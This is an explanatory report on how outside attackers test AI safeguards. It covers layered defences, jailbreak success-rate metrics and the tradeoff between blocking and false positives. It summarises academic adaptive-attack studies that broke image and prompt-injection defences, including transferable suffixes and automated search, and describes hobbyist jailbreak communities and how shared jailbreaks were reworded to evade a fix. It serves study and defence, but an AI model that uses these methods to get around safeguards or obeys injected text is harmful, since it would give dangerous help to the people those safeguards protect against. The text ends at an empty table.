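# Outside attackers and the robustness of AI safeguards

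## What is an AI safeguard, and who tries to break it?

An AI safeguard is any measure a developer adds to an AI model to stop it from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a biological weapon or working code for a cyberattack. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and the same knowledge can help a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. Developers try to block harmful uses while still allowing legitimate ones. The outsiders who test these safeguards include academics, hobbyists, people working for governments, people seeking cash rewards, and a few who want the harmful help itself.

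Companies mostly add strong safeguards when a model becomes capable enough to need them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, describes the usual arrangement in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A company sets capability thresholds, tests whether its models have reached them, and adds safeguards once a model could enable serious harm without them. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Fable 5 had reached that point. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and give malicious users abilities they could find nowhere else.

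### The layers, and one request passing through them

RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes an AI model, which is the trained neural network, from an AI system, which is the product a company builds around the model. Both can have safeguards. Refusal training is a safeguard on the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes it as teaching the model to decline harmful requests after its initial training on raw text. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. In monitoring after the fact, staff and software search stored conversations for patterns of misuse. Access limits determine who may use the model. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also includes maintenance, which keeps the other measures effective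 as new attacks appear.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a full set of layered safeguards. Suppose a man with no scientific training wants help making a toxin. He first has to pass an identity check to log in, which makes it hard for him to come back under another name. An input classifier then checks his question and, if it flags the question as harmful, rejects it immediately and logs the incident.

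If he disguises the question well enough to get past the first check, it reaches the model, whose refusal training should lead it to decline. If the disguise works there too, the model writes an answer, and an output classifier reads the question and answer together before he sees anything. This second check helps because a clever disguise on the question often does little to hide what the answer contains. If he keeps trying, the developer suspends his account, warns him and then bans him. In the worst cases, a person reviews the log and reports him to the authorities. If he succeeds and the developer finds out, it adds his method to the training data for the model and the classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours.

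Real systems vary this plan. When a classifier on Fable 5 fires, the system passes the request to a less capable Claude model, so the user usually still gets an answer. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, overriding contracts that had promised some customers no retention, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Access limits can split one model into two products. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. It kept the split in the next generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI is developing another layer that monitors the model's internal signals while it generates an answer and can interrupt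 it, according to Kumari's *Explained* (November 2026).

Developers stack layers because each one sometimes fails. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are independent, only one harmful request in a thousand gets through all three. In practice the misses overlap, because a disguise that gets a request past one layer may well get it past the next, so the true rate lies somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten. Measuring that rate requires attacking the whole system.

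### Jailbreaks and how to count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Types include role-play, disguised wording and slow steering over several exchanges. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor ones, which unlock something probably harmless that the classifier blocks as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. Universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of forbidden requests, worry developers most because someone planning an attack needs answers to many questions.

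Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. Clymer and colleagues require a mechanical procedure that turns any question into a prompt that the protected model answers as fully as an unprotected one would. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the non-profit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of attempts in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A technique that worked on eight out of ten chemical weapons questions would meet the second definition but not the first, so the number of universal jailbreaks reported depends on the definition used.

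The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of target requests, on which a safeguard fails. Kumari reports that Anthropic's early classifiers cut this rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. A low rate protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 tries against the first model and about 12 against the second. These estimates are rough, because some prompts will fail however often the attacker repeats them, and the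 developer may ban the account first.

### Why stricter blocking stops more harmless requests

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. False positives arise because harmful and harmless requests can look alike. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and a company's security staff look for the same software flaws that attackers do.

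It helps to think of a classifier as giving each request a danger score, with the developer choosing the score above which it blocks. Take a service that receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones in a day. The figures are invented, but their shape is typical:

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 100,000) | Share of all blocks that are false positives |
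|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70 | 100 | 59% |
| Middling | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| Strict | 99 | 10,000 | 99% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middling one stops 20 more harmful requests but blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 45 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from middling to strict stops only 9 more harmful requests and blocks another 9,000 harmless ones, or 1,000 for each. The last few harmful requests are the hardest to stop without blocking harmless ones because they look most like ordinary questions. Since harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, most blocks affect innocent users even at the lenient setting.

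Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At first it blocked almost all biology requests. In August 2026 it changed the biology classifier and reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules, retrained it and found that it still generally flagged dangerous material. At least part of the drop therefore came from a better classifier, and not just from a looser setting, which would have let more attacks through. But the announcement describes the effect on attackers only in words, without a figure.

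### The attackers and what each can see

An in-house red team, the developer's own staff who attack its systems before others do, has the most access. Its members can study the classifier's rules, test each layer alone and compare the answers with those of an unprotected copy of the model. Contracted testers get some of this access for a limited job, often before release. FAR.AI does such work for many developers. Its head, Adam Gleave, says that companies listen to the findings but contest their severity and decide alone when to fix them (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

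Government institutes negotiate access that private researchers rarely get. The UK's AI Security Institute tests safeguards before and after release, and in its 2025 trends report it found that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested two successive versions of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has promised its government partners early access to future models and their safeguards.

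Academics and hobbyists usually have the same access as customers, so they see only an answer or a block, and often cannot tell which layer of the defence stopped them. Academics can see far more when a developer publishes the model or the design of the defence. Both groups also take a risk that in-house staff do not, because probing for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out.

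A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. This removes some of that risk but adds other restrictions. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants get free access to a copy of the model with the live classifiers, a list of harmful biology questions to target, and up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. In return, they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

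An outside attacker is anyone who tests a safeguard without working for the developer to build or test it. FAR.AI counts as one when it tests independently, as it did for the leaderboard in July 2026, but not when it is under contract to a developer. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, against four flagship models, and then 500 combinations chosen by experts. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. Neither search found any in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the study gives only a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one in those two models. The study also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which can be powerful but are often more complex and expensive.

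### When did the developer miss something?

An outsider's success shows that the in-house team missed a flaw only if the developer had tested the safeguard against that kind of harm and had not known of the weakness. The leaderboard is strong evidence that outsiders broke Grok 4.5's safeguards, but it does not establish either of these conditions. SpaceXAI may have tested for these attacks and failed to find them, found them and released the model anyway, or never looked. Timm and colleagues argue that publicly described defences, already in use at other companies, would have prevented such failures, which suggests a lack of effort at least as much as a failure to notice the weakness.

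In a **confirmed miss**, all three parts hold up. The third is usually the hardest to prove because the evidence is inside the company. A developer can admit that a report surprised it. A quick repair after a report is weaker evidence, since the company may already have known about the flaw. A bounty payment is stronger evidence than a quick repair because Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that are new to it, though it alone judges what is new. Outsiders rarely learn the details of these payments because the agreement bars participants from discussing even jailbreaks that Anthropic has since fixed. Public records therefore probably undercount confirmed misses.

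An **accepted weakness** is a particular flaw that the developer knew of and chose to live with. Anthropic has published a list of activities that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover, such as cheating in games and solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It also says that it does not try to stop people from extracting the model's standing instructions. Someone who gets Fable 5 to do these things has not found a miss. However, Anthropic published the list only after it restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, so the list is poor evidence of what the company had accepted when outsiders reported flaws in June. Anthropic also said at the launch that making any model fully robust is probably impossible and that it expected people to find some jailbreaks. That forecast is too general to count as acceptance, because it would cover every flaw and leave nothing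 to count as a miss.

A claim is **disputed** when someone contests one of the three parts or the available evidence cannot settle it. Within days of Claude Fable 5's launch, a researcher announced that he had broken its safety controls, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not got past its classifiers (Daily Security Review, *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*). A claim can also remain unsettled because the company doesn't respond to it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it already knew about the jailbreak.

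Many disputes are about how serious a finding is, and the developer, which has a stake in the answer, usually grades the reports itself. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a first common scale for jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The scale grades what capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily others could use or discover the technique. Even a high grade would not make a disputed claim a confirmed miss, because the scale doesn't measure what the developer knew.

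## Why do defences that pass their authors' tests fail when academics attack them?

Academic research gives clearer evidence about missed flaws than commercial products do, because researchers who propose a defence publish what they claim for it and how they tested it. Other researchers can then attack the same defence and compare results. They have done this to batches of published defences since 2018, and most failed, including many that had looked almost unbreakable in their authors' own tests. Much of the difference between the original results and the later ones comes from the logic of testing.

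### A claim about every possible attack

To call a safeguard robust is to make a claim about every attack that anyone might try on it. Suppose *A* is the set of all attacks open to the attacker, and *s*(*a*) is the attack success rate of one attack *a*, counted over target requests. A determined attacker will look for the best attack in the set, so the failure rate that matters is the highest one:

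*R*(*A*) = max *s*(*a*), over every attack *a* in *A*

Nobody can try every attack in *A*. A real test tries a finite list, *T*, and reports the highest rate on that list:

*R*(*T*) = max *s*(*a*), over every attack *a* in *T*

Every attack in *T* also belongs to *A*, so *R*(*T*) can never be higher than *R*(*A*), and it may be far lower. Adding attacks to *T* can raise the reported rate but never reduce it. A test that breaks a safeguard therefore proves that the safeguard is weak, while a test that fails to break it shows only that the attacks tried don't work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the resulting asymmetry, in which an attacker has to find only one way through but a defender has to show that there is none.

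They also recommend a stricter score, which counts a target as lost if any attack on the list succeeds against it. Suppose one attack gets through on 40 requests out of 100 and a second gets through on a different 40. A defender who reports only the best single attack will report a 40% success rate, but someone who knows both attacks gets 80 answers.

The gap between *R*(*T*) and *R*(*A*) grows when the defender builds the defence with the same list of attacks used to test it. Imagine that 50 out of 1,000 known techniques work against a model. A research team collects 100 techniques, finds that 5 work, and trains the model until those 5 fail. Attacks now succeed 0% of the time on the team's test. Some of the other 45 will probably stop working too, because the training carries over to similar attacks. But the worst-case rate falls only if the strongest remaining attack is weaker than the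 strongest one was before training.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that any practical test is a stand-in for the true worst case, so a model can improve on the test without becoming safer. They showed that this happens in practice by using a different method to search for attacks, which cut the accuracy of several then-recent defences to nearly zero.

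Certified defences avoid this problem by using a mathematical proof to guarantee robustness, but according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), they still protected less well than the best defence without a proof. A proof also needs an exact definition of *A*. For image-recognition programs, researchers can define it as every change to the picture below a certain size. For a chatbot, *A* includes anything a person might type, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues, partly for these reasons, that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than it was for image recognition.

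### Image-recognition defences, 2018 to 2024

The longest record of defences failing under attack comes from image recognition, where an attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the program mislabels it. By 2018 researchers were proposing many defences, and Athalye and colleagues examined nine that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. The designers claimed that all nine would hold even against an attacker with full access to the model.

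Athalye and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they target. The standard attacks of the time measured how the program's answer would shift if each pixel changed a little, a signal known as the gradient, and followed it step by step towards a wrong answer. Seven of the nine defences hid or scrambled the gradient, sometimes unintentionally. The standard attacks then failed, which made the defences look robust, but altered pictures that could fool the program still existed. Athalye and colleagues estimated the gradient in other ways and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The designers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind and cut the program's accuracy on altered pictures from 32.8% to 0%.

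The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the program to classify the altered pictures correctly. Their designers had also made more modest claims. Under attack, one still labelled 47% of pictures correctly and the other 15%. Four years later, according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, adversarial training and its variants were still the only such defences that nobody had got around.

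Defences kept failing even as more designers tested them with adaptive attacks. In 2019 several of the same researchers published guidelines for such tests, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). According to its abstract, most papers that propose defences are quickly shown to be incorrect by other researchers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of designers who tested their defences with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got around every one.

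One defence, which its designers said kept 50.0% accuracy under attack, fell to 0.16% when academics attacked it. Another, which its designers said detected 71.4% of altered pictures, detected none. A third used so much randomness that it mislabelled an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the program made a mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues did all this with existing tools. They found that designers often borrowed an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defence without reworking it for their own. Others stopped their attacks too early. The designers of the defence that fell to 0.16% had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and had left out the types of attack best suited to their design.

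Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing. One team did not reply, and the other twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked. These twelve cases come close to the standard for a confirmed miss, because the designers had tested for the same kind of failure, published a claim that turned out to be wrong, and accepted the correction. Tramèr and colleagues also chose the defences before they knew which would fail, and reported on all of them, so they did not select only the ones that were easy to break.

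The problem continued after the guidelines were published. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examines a later image defence and reports that it has very little robustness. The paper also warns designers against relying on off-the-shelf packages of attacks, which had become a standard test by then.

### Attacks that carried over from open models to closed ones

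Image researchers usually had access to the whole model, but companies that run chatbots mostly keep their models' internal workings private, so an outsider can't measure the gradient. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got around this by preparing their attack on small models that anyone could download. They used an automated search to find strings of text that made these models comply with harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial chatbots.

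They tested 388 harmful requests. Without any attack, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of them, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 with none. With the strings, compliance rose to 46.9% for GPT-4, 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 66.0% for PaLM 2, but only to 2.1% for Claude 2. (The paper's running text gives slightly higher figures for the two OpenAI models.) One of the open models was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the attack carried over so well to OpenAI's models.

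These figures count a request as answered if any of the strings worked on it. The best single string succeeded on 36.1% of requests to PaLM 2, so trying the strings in turn nearly doubled the success rate. One member of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, and got nearly all of them answered.

Zou and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and Bosch, told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They believed nobody had reliably shown automatically generated attacks carrying over in this way before, so the companies' own testers had probably missed the problem. This evidence is weaker than the 2020 study's, because the paper doesn't establish what those testers knew.

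### Twelve defences for language models

Designers of defences for language models mostly tested them on fixed collections of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

Only two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to turn the model against its own user. They used four broad methods and chose whichever seemed most promising for each defence. The first follows the gradient. In the second, an attacking model practises against the defence and improves through reinforcement learning. The third is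 an automated search in which a language model proposes attacks, a second model scores them, and the search builds on the best. The fourth was a contest for human attackers. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

The twelve defences fall into four families:

- **Prompting** defences add instructions to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The automated search reached success rates of at least 95% against both on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RPO, which uses an optimised instruction to make the model refuse jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time.
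- **Training** defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed on 100% of requests in a standard set of harmful ones. StruQ failed in every case tested. The designers of MetaSecAlign had reported a success rate of 2% for a fixed set of attacks, and the search raised it to 96%.
- **Filtering** defences are classifiers. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, 94% against Meta's PromptGuard, 90% against Google's Model Armor and 71% against PIGuard.
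- **Secret-knowledge** defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the suspicious text. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues could make the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions. The search beat it 76% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B without knowing the design and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so hiding the design helped only a little.

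Nasr and colleagues also ran seven of the defences, and the undefended models, through the same set of tasks. In these tasks an AI agent handles things like emails and calendars while planted text tries to divert it. Comparing the fixed attacks with the adaptive search shows how much a defender's test can miss:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attacks, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
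|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a team that used them to test a useless filter on that model would have measured a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

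Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences gave no more robustness than having no defence. That is a fair summary of the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of the search from 75% to 47%. They expect a bigger search would raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, though they didn't run one. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but with it switched on, Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%, so much of the protection may come from blocking things indiscriminately.

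Most of the successful attacks didn't take long to find. When the search beat Spotlighting on Gemini, it typically needed 14 queries, compared with 13 with no defence. PIGuard raised that to 46. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand, because automated scoring can count an attack as a success when it has only exploited a quirk in the scoring.

### People against automated search

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They wrote text to plant in the agent's tasks, watched how the agent responded, and revised their attempts. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks after the first success. Participants did not know whether a defence was in place, so they adapted to the agent's responses rather than the defence's design. Nasr and colleagues report that participants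 still beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

Most individual attempts failed. On one travel task, the success rate against GPT-5 rounds to 0.0%, which means fewer than one submission in 2,000 worked, though the paper reports that someone did beat the challenge. An average over all submissions would make the system look almost perfectly safe, even though the attacker needed only one success.

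The averages are also a poor guide to how well the defences work. The paper compares success rates with and without a defence for 30 combinations of defence and model. In 17 of them, attempts succeeded more often with the defence on. The defences probably didn't help the attackers. Instead, the people who attacked each version may have differed in skill and practice.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of human skill, because it sets the combined efforts of hundreds of people against a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, or about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than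 the search. Nasr and colleagues think that several independent runs would have improved the search's score considerably. The results therefore show that a large group of people found weaknesses that one automated run missed, but not how much of the difference came from human ingenuity and how much from the number of attempts.

### Independent of the defence, or outside the industry?

These results don't prove that AI companies need outsiders, because nine of the fourteen people who wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to the affiliations that Nasr and colleagues give for the USENIX Security conference. The others came from universities and smaller companies. Google employed six of the people who attacked its own Model Armor. Most of the attackers shared a different trait, which was that they had not designed the defence they attacked.

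Even that separation was incomplete, because Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the automated search, had helped to design StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff, who helped to organise the contest, had written the guide to prompt sandwiching that the paper cites. Other designers had plenty of experience as attackers. David Wagner, who co-wrote the 2018 study, co-designed both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Andy Zou led the 2023 attack on commercial chatbots and later led the design of Circuit Breakers. Their defences still failed, so inexperience at attacking can't be the whole explanation.

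A better explanation may be that designers tend to stop testing a defence when their attacks no longer work, whereas outside attackers continue until one does. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, since they are often in the best position to find the weaknesses. None of the studies tested this explanation directly by having a defence's designers attack it with the same budget as the independent attackers.

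The later attackers also had better tools. The 2025 search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose attacks, and that model did not exist when Spotlighting and StruQ were published in 2024. Better tools can't explain the 2020 results, which Tramèr and colleagues got with methods that the defences' designers could have used themselves.

Much of the academic evidence, though not the 2025 contest, comes from a small network of specialists who kept returning to the same problem, so it does not show that large, uncoordinated crowds are needed to break defences. Nicholas Carlini, for example, co-wrote the 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2025 attack papers while working in turn at the University of California, Berkeley, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

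The results also apply only partly to the safeguards on commercial chatbots. Most of the twelve defences were research prototypes, although Model Armor is a commercial product and Meta and Protect AI had released their filters for others to use. Nasr and colleagues mainly tested each defence alone, whereas a company can combine several layers, ban accounts and watch for repeated attempts, all of which make it harder to send hundreds of queries. The researchers report that stacking more filters did not solve the problem in their tests, but they did not test bans or monitoring. The human contest covered only prompt injection, so it gives no direct evidence of how well people would do against safeguards on biological or chemical weapons.

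Nasr and colleagues also left out systems that make the agent settle its plan before it reads any outside text, so that planted instructions can't change which actions it takes. They did so because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs work only for a limited range of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful, but they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

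## What have hobbyist jailbreakers contributed?

Hobbyists began with much less information than the academics who broke published defences, who usually knew how those defences worked. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people with no special access typed odd requests into it to see what it would refuse, then posted screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of these early jailbreakers, reports that public demonstrations of failures appeared within hours of each big company's release of a new language model.

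### Who they are and why they do it

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google, so "hobbyist" describes their approach to jailbreaking better than it describes their jobs.

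Many of the jailbreakers said that curiosity or play was a major motive, and some hoped to make the models safer. They had no agreed name for the activity, and variously called it prompt engineering, gaming and alchemy. Inie and colleagues describe the work as a team effort because the jailbreakers, though not a formal team, borrowed and adapted one another's prompts and took care to give credit.

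All 28 interviewees said they meant no harm, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. They also recruited people who posted their jailbreaks openly, so the interviews can't show how many others were jailbreaking models in private for worse reasons.

The community has since grown. David McCarthy, a 34-year-old in San José, runs a group of almost 9,000 jailbreakers who share and discuss techniques, according to the Greek newspaper article *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (To Vima, 2026). He spends most of his time trying to break models from Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI, and calls it a constant obsession. Others in such groups are annoyed by the companies' filters, and a few have darker aims, according to the Greek magazine article *Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα* (LiFO).

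Some of the best hobbyists turn professional. Valen Tagliabue, who won a public jailbreaking contest, spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic to test Claude. He trained in psychology and cognitive science, and he specialises in putting emotional pressure on models. The work can be distressing. He cried on his terrace the day after one success, and he told the Guardian that spending hours manipulating something that answers back affects a person.

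### How a jailbreak spreads

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, measured this sharing over the community's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mostly on the labels users had given their own posts.

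At least 803 accounts posted these jailbreaks, and 632 of them did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. If no two of them shared the same prompt, these 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, supplied about 18% of the jailbreaks.

Shen and colleagues then sorted the prompts into 131 families of similar texts. About nine in ten were small. On average, a small family came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while a large one came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. They think users share and adapt the jailbreaks that work, and the rest soon disappear. Users' selection of working prompts is rough, since commenters often argued over whether a prompt worked at all.

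New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. Some took much longer because Discord users asked one another not to repost them in public, where they might be noticed. One family took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a developer who watched only Reddit would have learned of it almost five months late.

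### How well the shared jailbreaks worked, and what a fix achieved

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the eleven largest families. They combined each with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules forbade, and asked every question five times. They also tested 129 prompts from the less popular families. The table shows how often three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered:

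| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Popular jailbreaks, average | Popular jailbreaks, best | Less popular jailbreaks, average | Less popular jailbreaks, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The model answered so many questions without a jailbreak because the forbidden subjects included political lobbying and legal advice, which it rarely refused to discuss. The effect of jailbreaks is clearer for questions about illegal activity. The March version answered 5% of those without a jailbreak, 52% with an average popular one and all of them with the most effective one. These rates measure whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct.

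Jailbreaks that were public in the spring still worked on the June version, but most failed on the November one. By then, adding a popular jailbreak to a question made the model less likely to answer it. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when a jailbreak was attached. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. Such a safeguard could also block harmless prompts, because most jailbreaks in the collection resembled ordinary role-playing prompts.

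The fix worked less well against slightly reworded prompts and less popular ones. When Shen and colleagues altered a tenth of the words in the most effective popular jailbreak, its success rate rose from 48% to 86%. On average, they needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original success rate. Three of the less popular jailbreaks, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time.

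The researchers did this rewording themselves, so it shows how easily someone could get around a fix but doesn't measure how quickly hobbyists did. The evidence on hobbyists' speed is indirect. The average length of shared jailbreaks peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT updates with stronger safeguards. This is consistent with hobbyists responding within weeks, but longer prompts didn't necessarily work.

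A jailbreak that fails on a developer's latest model may keep working on older ones unless the developer updates the safeguards on every model it still sells. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic still sold Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, alongside its newer models.

### What hobbyists add to structured testing

Hobbyists can work on one problem for far longer than a tester hired for a limited job. The most active account Shen and colleagues found belonged to a Discord user who refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

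Hobbyists also bring ideas that a machine learning specialist might not think of. Attacking a chatbot doesn't require programming, so a game designer, for example, can use techniques from game design. Inie and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which people without technical training jailbroke language models effectively, though participants who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking highly tended to do better.

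The community's size helps most in finding rare, effective jailbreaks. Among the popular jailbreaks, 15 of 55 worked on GPT-3.5 more than 95% of the time, compared with 16 of the 129 less popular ones. A developer that collected only the best-known jailbreaks would have done well on average but missed some of the most effective. Hobbyists provide their jailbreaks for free, but the developer still has to pay for someone to sort through the less popular ones, a search that Shen and colleagues describe as slow and laborious.

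Finally, hobbyists attack the product that customers use, with whatever safeguards the company is running that day, so they also face the account bans that Nasr and colleagues left out of their tests. But they have no unprotected copy of the model to compare answers with, so they may overestimate what they have achieved.

### Which finds changed research or a safeguard?

The link from hobbyists to researchers is easy to document because researchers say where they got their prompts, but the link from hobbyists to developers is harder to trace.

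| What hobbyists produced | What followed | Label |
|---|---|---|
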